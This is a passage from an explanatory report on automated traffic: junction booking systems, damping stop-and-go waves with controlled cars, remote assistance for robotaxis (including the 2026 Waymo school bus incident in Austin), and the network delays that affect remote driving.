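Bookings can also break up a "green wave", in which engineers time a series of lights so that a group of cars meets green at each one. If a car on a long side road books before the group is close enough to do so, the whole group has to slow down for it.

In the last case, drivers can take a main road in 80 seconds or a short cut in 60. A traffic light where the routes rejoin delays cars from the short cut by nearly 30 seconds on average, so drivers stay on the main road. When a booking system removes that delay, everyone prefers the short cut. It can carry only 1,200 of the 1,800 cars that arrive each hour, so a queue grows by 600 cars an hour while demand lasts. To prevent this, engineers would have to delay or charge cars on the short cut even when no other car was in their way. The manager at the junction could not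 detect the queue, because it forms farther back.

Levin and colleagues then simulated three parts of the road network in Austin, Texas, with every car automated.

| Part of the network | Share of expected demand | Minutes per car with existing controls | Minutes per car with bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main roads with five sets of lights | 100% | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| I-35 motorway, with ordinary merging | 70% | 5.4 | 15.6 |
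| Downtown, 546 junctions | 100% | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Downtown streets are more equal in size, and drivers there can avoid a congested junction. On the motorway, most of the extra delay fell on cars trying to join it, though Levin and colleagues were not sure why. Bookings also worked better than traffic lights on the two main roads when there was little traffic. A city would therefore do better to choose junction by junction than to replace all its lights, and *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* looks for the best mix of bookings and lights.

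### A jam with no obstacle

Motorway traffic can come to a halt without a junction, a crash or roadworks. In dense traffic, one driver's small slowdown can grow from car to car, as it did in the strings of cars with unstable adaptive cruise control, until a car has to stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan produced a traffic jam on a track. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, 22 drivers went round a single-lane circuit of 230 metres at a steady 30 km/h, with about 10.5 metres of road for each car, including its own length. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave began to travel backwards through it. Some cars almost stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability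 in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, put the onset at roughly ten minutes after the start.

A jam formed on the circuit even though it had no bottleneck. This shows that jams can form without one, contrary to some traffic engineers' belief that every jam can be traced to a bottleneck somewhere along the road. The experiment cannot show how many jams on real roads start this way, because lane changes are a common trigger there and cars on a closed circuit can't leave when it gets crowded.

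### One controlled car on a circular track

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track. They could control the speed of one car, while a trained driver steered it. Waves appeared within three minutes in every run, much sooner than in Japan, perhaps because the researchers had told the other drivers to concentrate on closing gaps.

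The controlled car tried to hold the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, then used the gap to avoid braking when that car slowed. Drivers behind it had a steadier car to follow, and the stop-and-go wave faded.

| Who controlled the car's speed | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed set by the researchers | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
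| Trained human driver, given a target speed | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the target itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Each row compares a run's best period under control with the period when waves first appeared, so the figures somewhat overstate the benefit. The gain in cars per hour is the least convincing, because in the run with the largest gain, the rate rose further after the researchers switched the controller off. The evidence that control smoothed traffic is stronger, because the wave came back once control stopped.

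The target speed had to be nearly exact. At 7.5 m/s the controlled car matched the traffic almost perfectly, but at 8 m/s it kept catching up with the car ahead, and a wave formed again.

A person could also damp the wave, so a machine's quick reactions were not essential here. But that driver needed practice and an observer to work out the average speed from the previous lap. An ordinary commuter has neither and gets little personal benefit from leaving a gap. The software in the last row of the table needed no observer because it averaged the car's own speed over 38 seconds.

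### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On a motorway, drivers can change lanes and new cars keep arriving. CIRCLES, a consortium of four US universities working with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department, tested the idea there with 100 specially equipped cars. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* dates the test to 14–18 November 2022. It took place near Nashville on Interstate 24, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. According to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), 276 cameras cover all lanes of a 4.2-mile stretch, so researchers could also track the uncontrolled cars.

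*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the project's main paper, published in February 2025, describes a control system with two layers. A central speed planner combined traffic data from outside suppliers with measurements from the test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in each car then adjusted the car's speed by overriding the factory cruise control.

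Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, explain how one of the 100 cars used its target. Its acceleration was the lowest of three values:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_MPC)

The second value steers the speed towards the target, and the third anticipates what the car ahead will do. The first keeps the car below a safe speed,

v_safe = √(2b(h − s₀ + v_L²/2b_L))

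where h is the gap, s₀ a reserve distance, v_L the speed of the car ahead, and b and b_L the hardest braking of the two cars. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, the gap is 25 metres after subtracting the reserve, and both cars can brake at 6 m/s², the safe speed is 20 m/s. Because the controller always takes the lowest acceleration, a mistaken target from the planner could make the car too slow but should not make it follow dangerously fast. The formula still depends on the car's sensor. Several times during the test, the sensor lost the car ahead, which could make the gap look much longer than it was.

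Hayat and colleagues analysed this car's run in the morning rush hour of 16 November. Speed variance was 50 per cent lower in the 1.4 kilometres of traffic behind it than in the traffic ahead. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 metres. The evidence comes from an open road, but from only one car on one morning. Traffic waves also vary naturally along a motorway, so some of the difference may be chance.

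At a plausible density of 40 cars per kilometre for a congested lane, the 600 metres would hold 24 cars. Keeping every lane of a motorway smooth would therefore take roughly one controlled car in 25, or 4 per cent. CIRCLES expected the share in the test to be between 1 and 3 per cent.

Other cars in the test used controllers built with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, in this case in a traffic simulator. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes how the team developed them. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary on brainai-pro.pages.dev of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, reports that the road test produced energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. That figure does not apply to all the traffic on the motorway.

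The 2026 emissions study uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories, recorded on the same road during weekday peaks over nine weeks, to estimate how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid. This potential reduction is separate from what the 100 cars achieved.

Software can also influence human drivers directly by changing the speed limits on overhead signs. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes learned controllers that do this on a real road. Signs reach every driver, but they are expensive to install, so they can't be spaced as closely as controlled cars.

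### Who decides what the software should achieve

People have to choose the objective for a booking system or speed planner. Traffic engineers in this role are above the loop. They determine which cars tend to wait, but not when a particular car crosses.

Suppose a bus with 40 passengers and ten cars with 15 people between them need the same part of a junction, and each vehicle that waits loses 10 seconds. If the engineers have set the software to minimise delay per vehicle, the bus waits, because that adds 10 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 100. If they have set it to minimise delay per person, the cars wait, because that adds 150 person-seconds instead of 400. The software can do either calculation, but it has no basis for choosing between them.

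Emergency vehicles need a separate rule. In Dresner and Stone's version, when an ambulance approaches, the manager grants reservations only to cars in the ambulance's lane, so that those in front can move out of its way. If the manager refused all other vehicles, the ambulance could get stuck behind the cars in front. In the simulation, ambulances had shorter delays than other vehicles, and the advantage grew with traffic. *LIDSA* (2026) criticises reservation methods for having no built-in way to weigh priority, intention or context, and proposes software that assigns right of way on those grounds. Dresner and Stone's rule partly answers the criticism, but engineers have to add a similar rule for each kind of priority they want.

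A more contentious option is to sell priority. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines the questions raised by junction auctions, which give drivers preferential access according to how much they value their time. Bids also depend on how much money drivers have. In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles found that much of the benefit over first come, first served came from the auction's random effect, which gave longer queues a larger share of the junction. If that holds on real roads, a city could get much of the improvement by using a lottery instead of charging drivers.

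Engineers can also change the rule later. In Dresner and Stone's design, cars work the same way whatever rule the manager uses, so a city could use bookings at night and imitate traffic lights during the day without altering any car. The city could also suspend bookings for roadworks or a parade, just as the police can close a street.

After a crash, a person would be too slow to suspend the system. The manager cannot reliably withdraw a reservation it has already granted, and at ten cars a second, another 50 would reach the junction in the five seconds a person might take to notice. The software therefore has to stop granting reservations automatically. Dresner and Stone leave open how to restart the junction afterwards, and a traffic engineer would have time to make that decision.

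## Remote assistance, in which a human advises and the vehicle decides

Rules written in advance cannot cover every situation a driverless car encounters, so when the software cannot determine what to do, the car can send a question to a person in an operations centre. The car keeps driving itself or waits until an answer comes. Companies call the answer advice because the automated driving system can reject it. Critics argue that a person whose answer makes the car move has made a driving decision, regardless of their job title.

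Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a developer of driverless lorries, likens the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, saying that they follow a flight throughout while its own staff deal with single requests. Lawyers or policy staff signed six of the seven replies, so the replies are better evidence of how the companies designed the work than of how well it goes.

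### What makes a vehicle ask

On its way from the station to the hospital, the automated car reaches a delivery van blocking its lane. The sensors easily detect the van, but they don't show whether it will move off in ten seconds or stay for half an hour. The only way past crosses the centre line, so the car stops and requests remote assistance.

Companies set different thresholds for requesting remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the ADS could confidently continue alone. May Mobility, which supplies driverless vehicles for public transport and ride-hailing, requires approval for any manoeuvre that may fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Tesla passengers can also ask for help and talk to the operator.

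The ADS requests help only if it detects that it can't handle a situation. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, attributes many robotaxi incidents to a failure of this detection. He warns that machine-learning software can be overconfident about anything unlike its training data. Cars from two companies, for example, have mishandled freshly poured concrete at roadworks. A remote assistant can't help in such cases because the ADS sends no request.

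Remote assistants are of little help in a sudden emergency. Koopman estimates that a person brought into a chaotic scene without warning may need 45 seconds or a minute to make sense of it. Waymo's design allows for this by leaving collision avoidance entirely to the ADS. Remote assistance suits a car that has already reached a stable position but cannot determine how to continue.

### Finding a person and showing them the road

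Waymo's software sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of question, and agents can open only the tools they have passed tests on. The simplest jobs include checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle requires more training. A senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them.

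The agent has not been watching the trip, so the screen has to provide context quickly. Waymo's *Fleet response* describes live video from the outside cameras, a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and a control for rewinding the footage. Zoox also shows its staff, whom it calls tacticians, the ADS's next planned action. Motional's agents cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

A remote assistant has only seconds to understand the situation, far less time than Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves, although deciding whether a van is parked takes much less background knowledge than running a plant. The 3D drawing helps, but it shows the car's own interpretation of the scene, so an assistant who relies on it may repeat the car's mistake. Only the camera pictures let the assistant check the scene independently.

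### Answers, from one word to a whole path

Most exchanges between Waymo's cars and its remote agents are questions and answers. If roadworkers have set out cones in an unusual pattern, the car may send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. An agent can answer yes or no, mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with the question. The agent approves it or suggests an alternative, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

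The agent helping the car behind the van might notice that the van's hazard lights are on and that someone is carrying boxes into a shop. The agent could then label the van as parked and leave the rest to the planning software, or draw a path across the centre line. Some paths take a car where it would not normally go. Waymo's cars do not ordinarily cross private driveways, but the company describes one that did so, with help from an agent's guidance, to make room for a lorry on a narrow, blocked street.

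### How the vehicle checks an answer

The ADS keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer. The van may drive off, or a gap in the traffic may make the answer unnecessary. Waymo reports that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered. When an agent does answer, the exchange takes seconds, nearly all of which the agent spends reading and thinking.

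By then the road may have changed, so the ADS compares the answer with its latest sensor readings. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion. May Mobility's software can likewise reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if no answer comes, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if the connection fails, and the company may send someone to any car it can't help remotely.

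These checks catch some mistakes much better than others. An ADS can measure whether an oncoming car blocks a suggested path. It has less basis for checking a remote assistant's answer about what something means, because its own interpretation was already too uncertain to act on.

| Form of answer | Example | What the ADS can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether a bus has its warning signals on | Its own uncertain reading of the signals |
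| Label | Which lane a row of cones closes | Its own uncertain reading of the cones, and whether the lane looks clear |
| Suggested path | Round a van, across the centre line | The measured position and speed of everything nearby |
| Approval of a manoeuvre | Two lane changes in a row | The same measurements, at the moment the car moves |

The check should therefore catch a wrong path that leads towards a cyclist, but it may miss a wrong yes-or-no answer about a traffic rule if the road ahead is physically clear.

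### Five companies compared

| Company | What starts the contact | What the remote person may do | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A request from the ADS | Answer questions, mark lanes, propose paths | None, apart from an unused tool for easing a stopped car off a fast road |
| Tesla | A request from the ADS or a passenger | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or back, restart its systems | Yes, at low speed and as a last resort |
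| Zoox | A request from the ADS, though staff also monitor the fleet | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None |
| Aurora | A request from the lorry | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | A request to approve a choice outside normal behaviour | Approve it or suggest another | None |

Tesla differs most from the other companies, partly because its operators can sometimes drive the car. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every company gave an assurance that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter describes something slightly different, a "safety envelope" that limits what operators can command. Its software checks the connection and the car's health before accepting any command, caps speed and acceleration, and allows direct control to begin only when the car is stationary. These limits reduce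 the harm a bad command can do, but they don't quite amount to judging whether the command is sensible.

Waymo's agents do not monitor a car until they receive a request, whereas Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but, in the company's words, are not "in the loop" until the ADS requests help. Motional wrote that it has no remote assistance operators, only "Remote Vehicle Assistance", but the work it describes, approving plans and suggesting paths, is nearly identical to what May Mobility's staff do.

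### Following the answer into the software

Shi and colleagues propose classifying remote work only by where the human's answer enters the vehicle's processing, whatever the worker's job title. The label "parked" enters at the sensing stage and a path across the centre line enters at the planning stage, so both are assistance. By this test, Zoox, Aurora and May Mobility only assist, while Tesla assists most of the time and drives when an operator takes direct control. Waymo also assists, but its unused tool is a borderline case because it moves the car at fixed steering angles.

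Shi and colleagues also count it as assistance when a person helps without a request from the car, for example by switching it off after noticing a defect. They do not treat remote monitoring as a separate job, because people can monitor well only if they know what they are supposed to detect and react to.

The framework also includes a warning missing from the companies' letters. If an ADS detects an object ahead and an assistant tells it that the area is safe to drive over, the ADS may disregard the object. This is harmless if the object is a shadow, but if it is a lump of concrete, the mistaken answer has disabled the vehicle's own safeguard against hitting it. Shi and colleagues consider a vehicle to be outside its operational design domain when it is directed in this way into an area it would not have entered by itself, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there. They therefore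 require the assistant to keep watching until the vehicle is back within its domain.

That requirement does not fit well with a system in which agents answer a request and return to a pool. The mismatch would not matter if no answer ever took a car outside its domain, and the companies say that the ADS keeps avoiding collisions throughout. But some requests are made to get a path the car would not have chosen alone, so the companies ought to be able to show that their software still works properly on such paths.

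Under German law, a Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if continuing would break a traffic rule. A "technical supervisor" then approves a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed or suggests another. The vehicle must verify the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it could endanger somebody. The supervisor therefore decides whether an exception to the rules is justified, while the vehicle checks only whether it is dangerous. Shi and colleagues class the supervisor as a remote assistant because the vehicle performs the whole driving task.

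### The school bus in Austin

On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The road has two through lanes each way and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US safety board's preliminary account, gives the order of events.

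1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this one travelling in the Waymo's direction.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

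Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, who had no remote assistant to blame.

The Waymo handled the difficult part correctly by detecting its software's uncertainty and stopping. The human agent then gave wrong advice, and the software followed it. Markey's office suggested that the agent might have seen an outdated picture or lacked a US driving licence. Both explanations seem unlikely, because the normal transmission delay to Waymo's American centres is a fraction of a second, far too short to hide signals that stayed on while four cars went by, and the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines.

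The design of the question may have contributed to the error. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" does not show which part the agent got wrong. The agent may also have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus had finished loading. Waymo assesses its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could discourage them from checking again. These explanations are conjecture until the NTSB reports what the agent saw.

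The January case had a different cause from Waymo's recall a month earlier, although the two failures would have looked the same from the kerb. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for school buses in the autumn of 2025 set off again because the ADS had calculated that they were in the bus's way. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and corrected it in November by giving priority to staying still. That correction could not prevent the January failure, in which a person gave the wrong answer.

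### Whether the agent was inside the loop

The agent in Michigan did not steer, set the speed or choose the path, but the car had been standing still and moved only after the agent answered "No". On the evidence so far, the agent was in the loop only for the decision whether to go.

The agent could start a manoeuvre but could not brake for a child who ran out from behind the bus. Waymo stated in its recall filing that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working whenever its cars passed a bus. This is a reasonable defence with regard to collisions. But the law makes drivers wait so that a child's safety does not depend on anyone's reactions, and the agent's wrong answer removed that protection.

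The ADS keeps evaluating the scene while it waits, so it might have been about to leave regardless of the agent's answer. The order of events makes this unlikely, but ruling it out would require the car's logs.

### The argument over who is driving

Koopman holds that remote assistants perform part of the driving task. Besides the Austin case, he relies on one in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the junction and was involved in an incident with a crossing vehicle that had right of way, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman points out that anyone else who decided to enter a junction on red would normally count as the driver.

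Waymo says the ADS keeps control throughout remote assistance. Yoshida's *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that remote staff give the vehicle an extra input while it remains in charge of the driving task. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the system can use or reject their input, and that nobody monitors a car continuously.

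Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* by comparing the extra input to an accelerator pedal. In a modern car the pedal is only one of many signals that a computer uses to set the power at the wheels, yet the person pressing it is driving. The comparison is incomplete because a pedal command acts on the power directly, while a remote answer goes through planning software that may discard it. That difference is substantial for a suggested path, but it did not matter in the case of the bus in Austin. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, remarks that the computer's ability to reject bad advice apparently does not extend to school buses.

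J3016's wording gives each side some support. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, so a person who tells a waiting car that a light is green has done some of that task, which sounds like remote driving. But the person has also given information to a vehicle that cannot manage a situation, which the standard calls remote assistance. The test that Shi and colleagues propose removes this overlap.

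Koopman's criterion for who counts as a driver is too broad. He suggests that anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is in some sense a driver, so a police officer who mistakenly waves a car into a collision at a junction would be driving it. Level 2 is also a poor description of a Waymo waiting for help, though Koopman argues that the car could be said to drop to that level for a few tens of seconds. A Level 2 driver watches the road throughout and can take the wheel, and a Waymo agent can do neither.

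Koopman is more persuasive in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, where he no longer chooses between two labels. He accepts that assistants are not steering cars remotely and sorts the people around an automated vehicle into six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. A decider has a vote on what the system does next, which describes the Austin agent well.

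A responder deals with the aftermath of a collision, including whether the car can safely move. After a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The decision to move can be critical. A robotaxi from Cruise, a former competitor, struck a woman in San Francisco and then moved without waiting for remote help, dragging her underneath it.

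In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's programme, including whether the work counted as assistance or driving, and confirmed that it followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body linked to SAE. Aurora took a leading part in writing the consortium's definitions. The audit has not ended the argument, and Koopman strongly disagrees with any reading of the guidance that gives assistants no role in safety. An audit of this kind can show that a company meets a definition, but not that the definition separates assistance from driving correctly.

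### Seven refusals to publish a number

How much the dispute matters depends on how often people help. Markey asked each company how many assistance sessions it has per mile or per trip, and in what share of them the human's input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven declined to give either figure.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often people step in. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the numbers would mislead because companies count differently. Waymo treated its figures as confidential and added that the raw number of requests reveals little about its system, since most requests resolve themselves. Tesla's letter did not answer the question. Motional came closest to giving a statistic, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. The drop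 shows that its cars have learned to get round obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show how often people step in.

Markey's office concluded that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. Waymo reasonably argues that a count of requests alone is a poor measure, and Koopman gives a better reason for caution than commercial secrecy: if managers are pressed to reduce requests, their cars may not request help when they should. For example, Waymo's count would have looked better if its car in Austin had passed the bus without requesting help.

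A more useful measure would follow a request through to its consequences. The number of wrong moves per mile that result from human answers is roughly

r × h × w × (1 − c)

where r is the number of requests per mile, h the share that a person answers before the ADS resolves them, w the share of those answers that are wrong, and c the share of wrong answers that the ADS catches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car sends one request every 100 miles, people answer a tenth of them, 1 per cent of the answers are wrong and the ADS catches half of the errors. That gives five wrong moves per million miles, or 20 a week for a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026. Most would probably be harmless, but the real values could be far lower or higher, and no company has published any of the four.

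### Evidence that would decide the matter

Experiments can test whether the vehicle really decides, but they cannot settle the part of the disagreement that is about the word "driver".

Engineers could replay the Austin scene in simulation with the agent answering "Yes", answering "No" or not replying. If the car leaves only when the reply is "No", the human made the decision. If it leaves every time, the reply made no difference and Waymo has a software fault to correct. The companies already keep much of the data these tests need. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and Aurora begins recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool.

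A broader test would give the ADS deliberately wrong answers in many recorded scenes and count how often it refuses them. The results would need to separate answers that direct the car toward a physical hazard from answers that misstate a signal or a rule. Waymo checks before every software release that its system refuses unsafe paths, so it may already have good figures for physical hazards. A high refusal rate for wrong answers about lights and stop arms would strongly support the company's account, while a low rate would mean that the person decides those questions and the vehicle carries out the decision.

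Official investigators may publish some of this evidence first. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident, and Koopman expected its report to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the board is also looking at a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms, and one that went the wrong way on a university campus.

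NHTSA's recall query also covers the causes of the school bus incidents that followed Waymo's software correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If the agency publishes the cause of each incident, the findings will show how many cars passed a bus on their own and how many did so after a remote assistant answered the car's question.

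## Remote driving over a network

A remote driver uses a wheel and pedals to control the car over a mobile network, whereas a remote assistant only answers questions while the ADS keeps driving. The network delays both the driver's view of the road and the car's response to the controls, and it sometimes fails altogether.

### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a remote driver steers the automated car round the delivery van. Cameras on the car film the road, and a computer compresses the video to fit a mobile connection. The network's uplink carries the video to a control centre, where another computer decodes and displays it. The driver checks for oncoming traffic and turns the wheel. Electronics convert the movement into data, and the downlink carries the data back to the car, where a computer converts it into steering commands.

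Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed this whole loop on a research car in Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to the remote steering wheel and the car's own wheel, and used a lamp in front of the camera to time the picture. On commercial 4G and 5G networks, the delay averaged about 500 milliseconds (ms), not counting the driver's reaction. Up to 60 per cent of that was the time the command took to reach the car. Most earlier studies timed only the picture, so they may have missed more than half the delay. The car was parked throughout, so the figure leaves out any extra delay from driving between mobile masts.

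A faster network would remove only part of the delay. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites tests of a Munich system in which video took 150 to 200 ms to reach the driver. Using 4G instead of a cable accounted for about 36 ms of that. Cameras, video processing and screens caused much of the rest.

A car travels 3.4 metres in 250 ms at 30 mph, and 1.1 metres at 10 mph. Those distances double at the Luxembourg delay of 500 ms.

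Network delay adds to a remote driver's reaction time. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, a surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the brake, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds, the brakes start to act after 2.0 seconds. At 30 mph, the car needs about 40 metres in total to stop, compared with 33 metres with a driver in the car. If a child runs out 33 metres ahead, a driver in the car just stops in time, but a remote driver hits the child at about 22 mph. These figures are rough because the Luxembourg team timed steering, and a brake command may take more or less time.

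The remote driver could restore the 33-metre stopping distance by slowing to about 26 mph. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, developed software that recommends a lower speed as network delay grows, taking into account the braking distance, the vehicle ahead and any bends.

Slowing down helps less with steering. A driver in the car corrects the steering continuously, with a lag of about 0.2 seconds. With another half-second of delay, a remote driver sees the effect of each correction late, may turn the wheel too far, and then has to turn it back. Strings of cars whose cruise control reacts slowly overshoot for much the same reason.

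### How much delay a driver can tolerate

Neumeier's thesis describes the best-known experiment, from 2019, in detail. Twenty-eight people drove a simulator with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers delayed the picture and the commands by 0, 150 or 300 ms each, which gave round-trip delays of 0, 300 or 600 ms. The simulator added another 67 ms.

| Task or measure | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
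|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom round pylons, median speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Winding road, median speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Parking, median speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Reported workload | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

In the slalom, participants slowed down at both delays and left the lane significantly more often at the longer one. Parking showed no significant differences. Neumeier considers a round-trip delay below 300 ms sufficient for skilled, trained operators, though he accepts that even 300 ms may be too much for a task like the slalom. His participants had only a short practice drive, so the limit for trained operators is his judgement rather than a measured result.

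Other researchers have arrived at quite different limits for delay. Provost and colleagues cite one recommendation of at most 170 ms, and another study in which performance began to decline at 100 ms and became unacceptable above 500 ms. The Luxembourg car would exceed the 170 ms limit and be close to the 500 ms one.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people in a simulator on problems that make an ADS stop, such as roadworks, a faulty traffic light and pedestrians getting off a bus. They added 100 or 300 ms of delay and transmitted the video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. Their system had a delay of 413 ms before they added any, so even the shortest delay exceeded Neumeier's recommended limit.

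Adding 300 ms of delay instead of 100 ms made drivers reverse the steering wheel more often, which is consistent with overcorrecting. They also crashed 2.29 times as often, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55. There were too few crashes to tell whether the longer delay was more dangerous. Average speed changed little, which is not very reassuring, since a driver can keep up speed while losing precision.

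The team also reports that strain showed in heart rate earlier than in questionnaires, and suggests using heart rate to warn of overload. That result needs checking because, in the published model, both heart rate and the time between beats rise with delay, when one should fall as the other rises.

### Uneven delay and a partial view

The delay on a mobile network varies from message to message. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis of ITS-G5 and Cellular* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people coped better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. This is plausible because a driver can learn to steer slightly early to allow for a constant delay, but not for one that keeps changing.

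Neumeier did not find that variable delay clearly made driving worse. His test was weak, however, because the delay changed only between sections of a track, while on a real connection it can change within a single bend. He also had to compare that track with a differently shaped one, and he advises caution about the result.

In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (2019), Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues measured network performance from cars on German roads. They concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much for drivers to rely on it everywhere. One remedy is to approve remote driving only on roads with good coverage.

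When network capacity drops, the system has to compress the video more heavily, and the driver sees less detail. In the Munich experiment, drivers with 300 ms of added delay kept within 2 km/h of their best-case speed when the video used 2,000 kilobits per second. At 500 kilobits per second, the researchers could not show that drivers stayed within that margin. Remote drivers may therefore be able to manage with either delayed or poor-quality video, but have more trouble when it is both.

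Even a sharp picture with little delay gives a remote driver less information than a driver in the car has. The Munich drivers had three large screens showing the views ahead and to either side, and sat in a seat that did not move. A driver in the car can lean forward to look past the van, feel the tyres begin to slide and sense how hard the brakes are working. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024), in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, argue that this physical separation makes both monitoring and control harder. They therefore try to simplify the operator's task rather than assume that a remote workstation should imitate a driver's seat.

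### The delays that companies reported

In 2026, five US companies told Senator Markey's staff how long the delay is between their vehicles and their remote workers. The figures are one-way, so a round trip takes roughly twice as long.

| Company | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Median of about 150 ms to US centres and 250 ms to centres abroad |
| May Mobility | Usually 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
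| Nuro, which supplies driverless technology to carmakers | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

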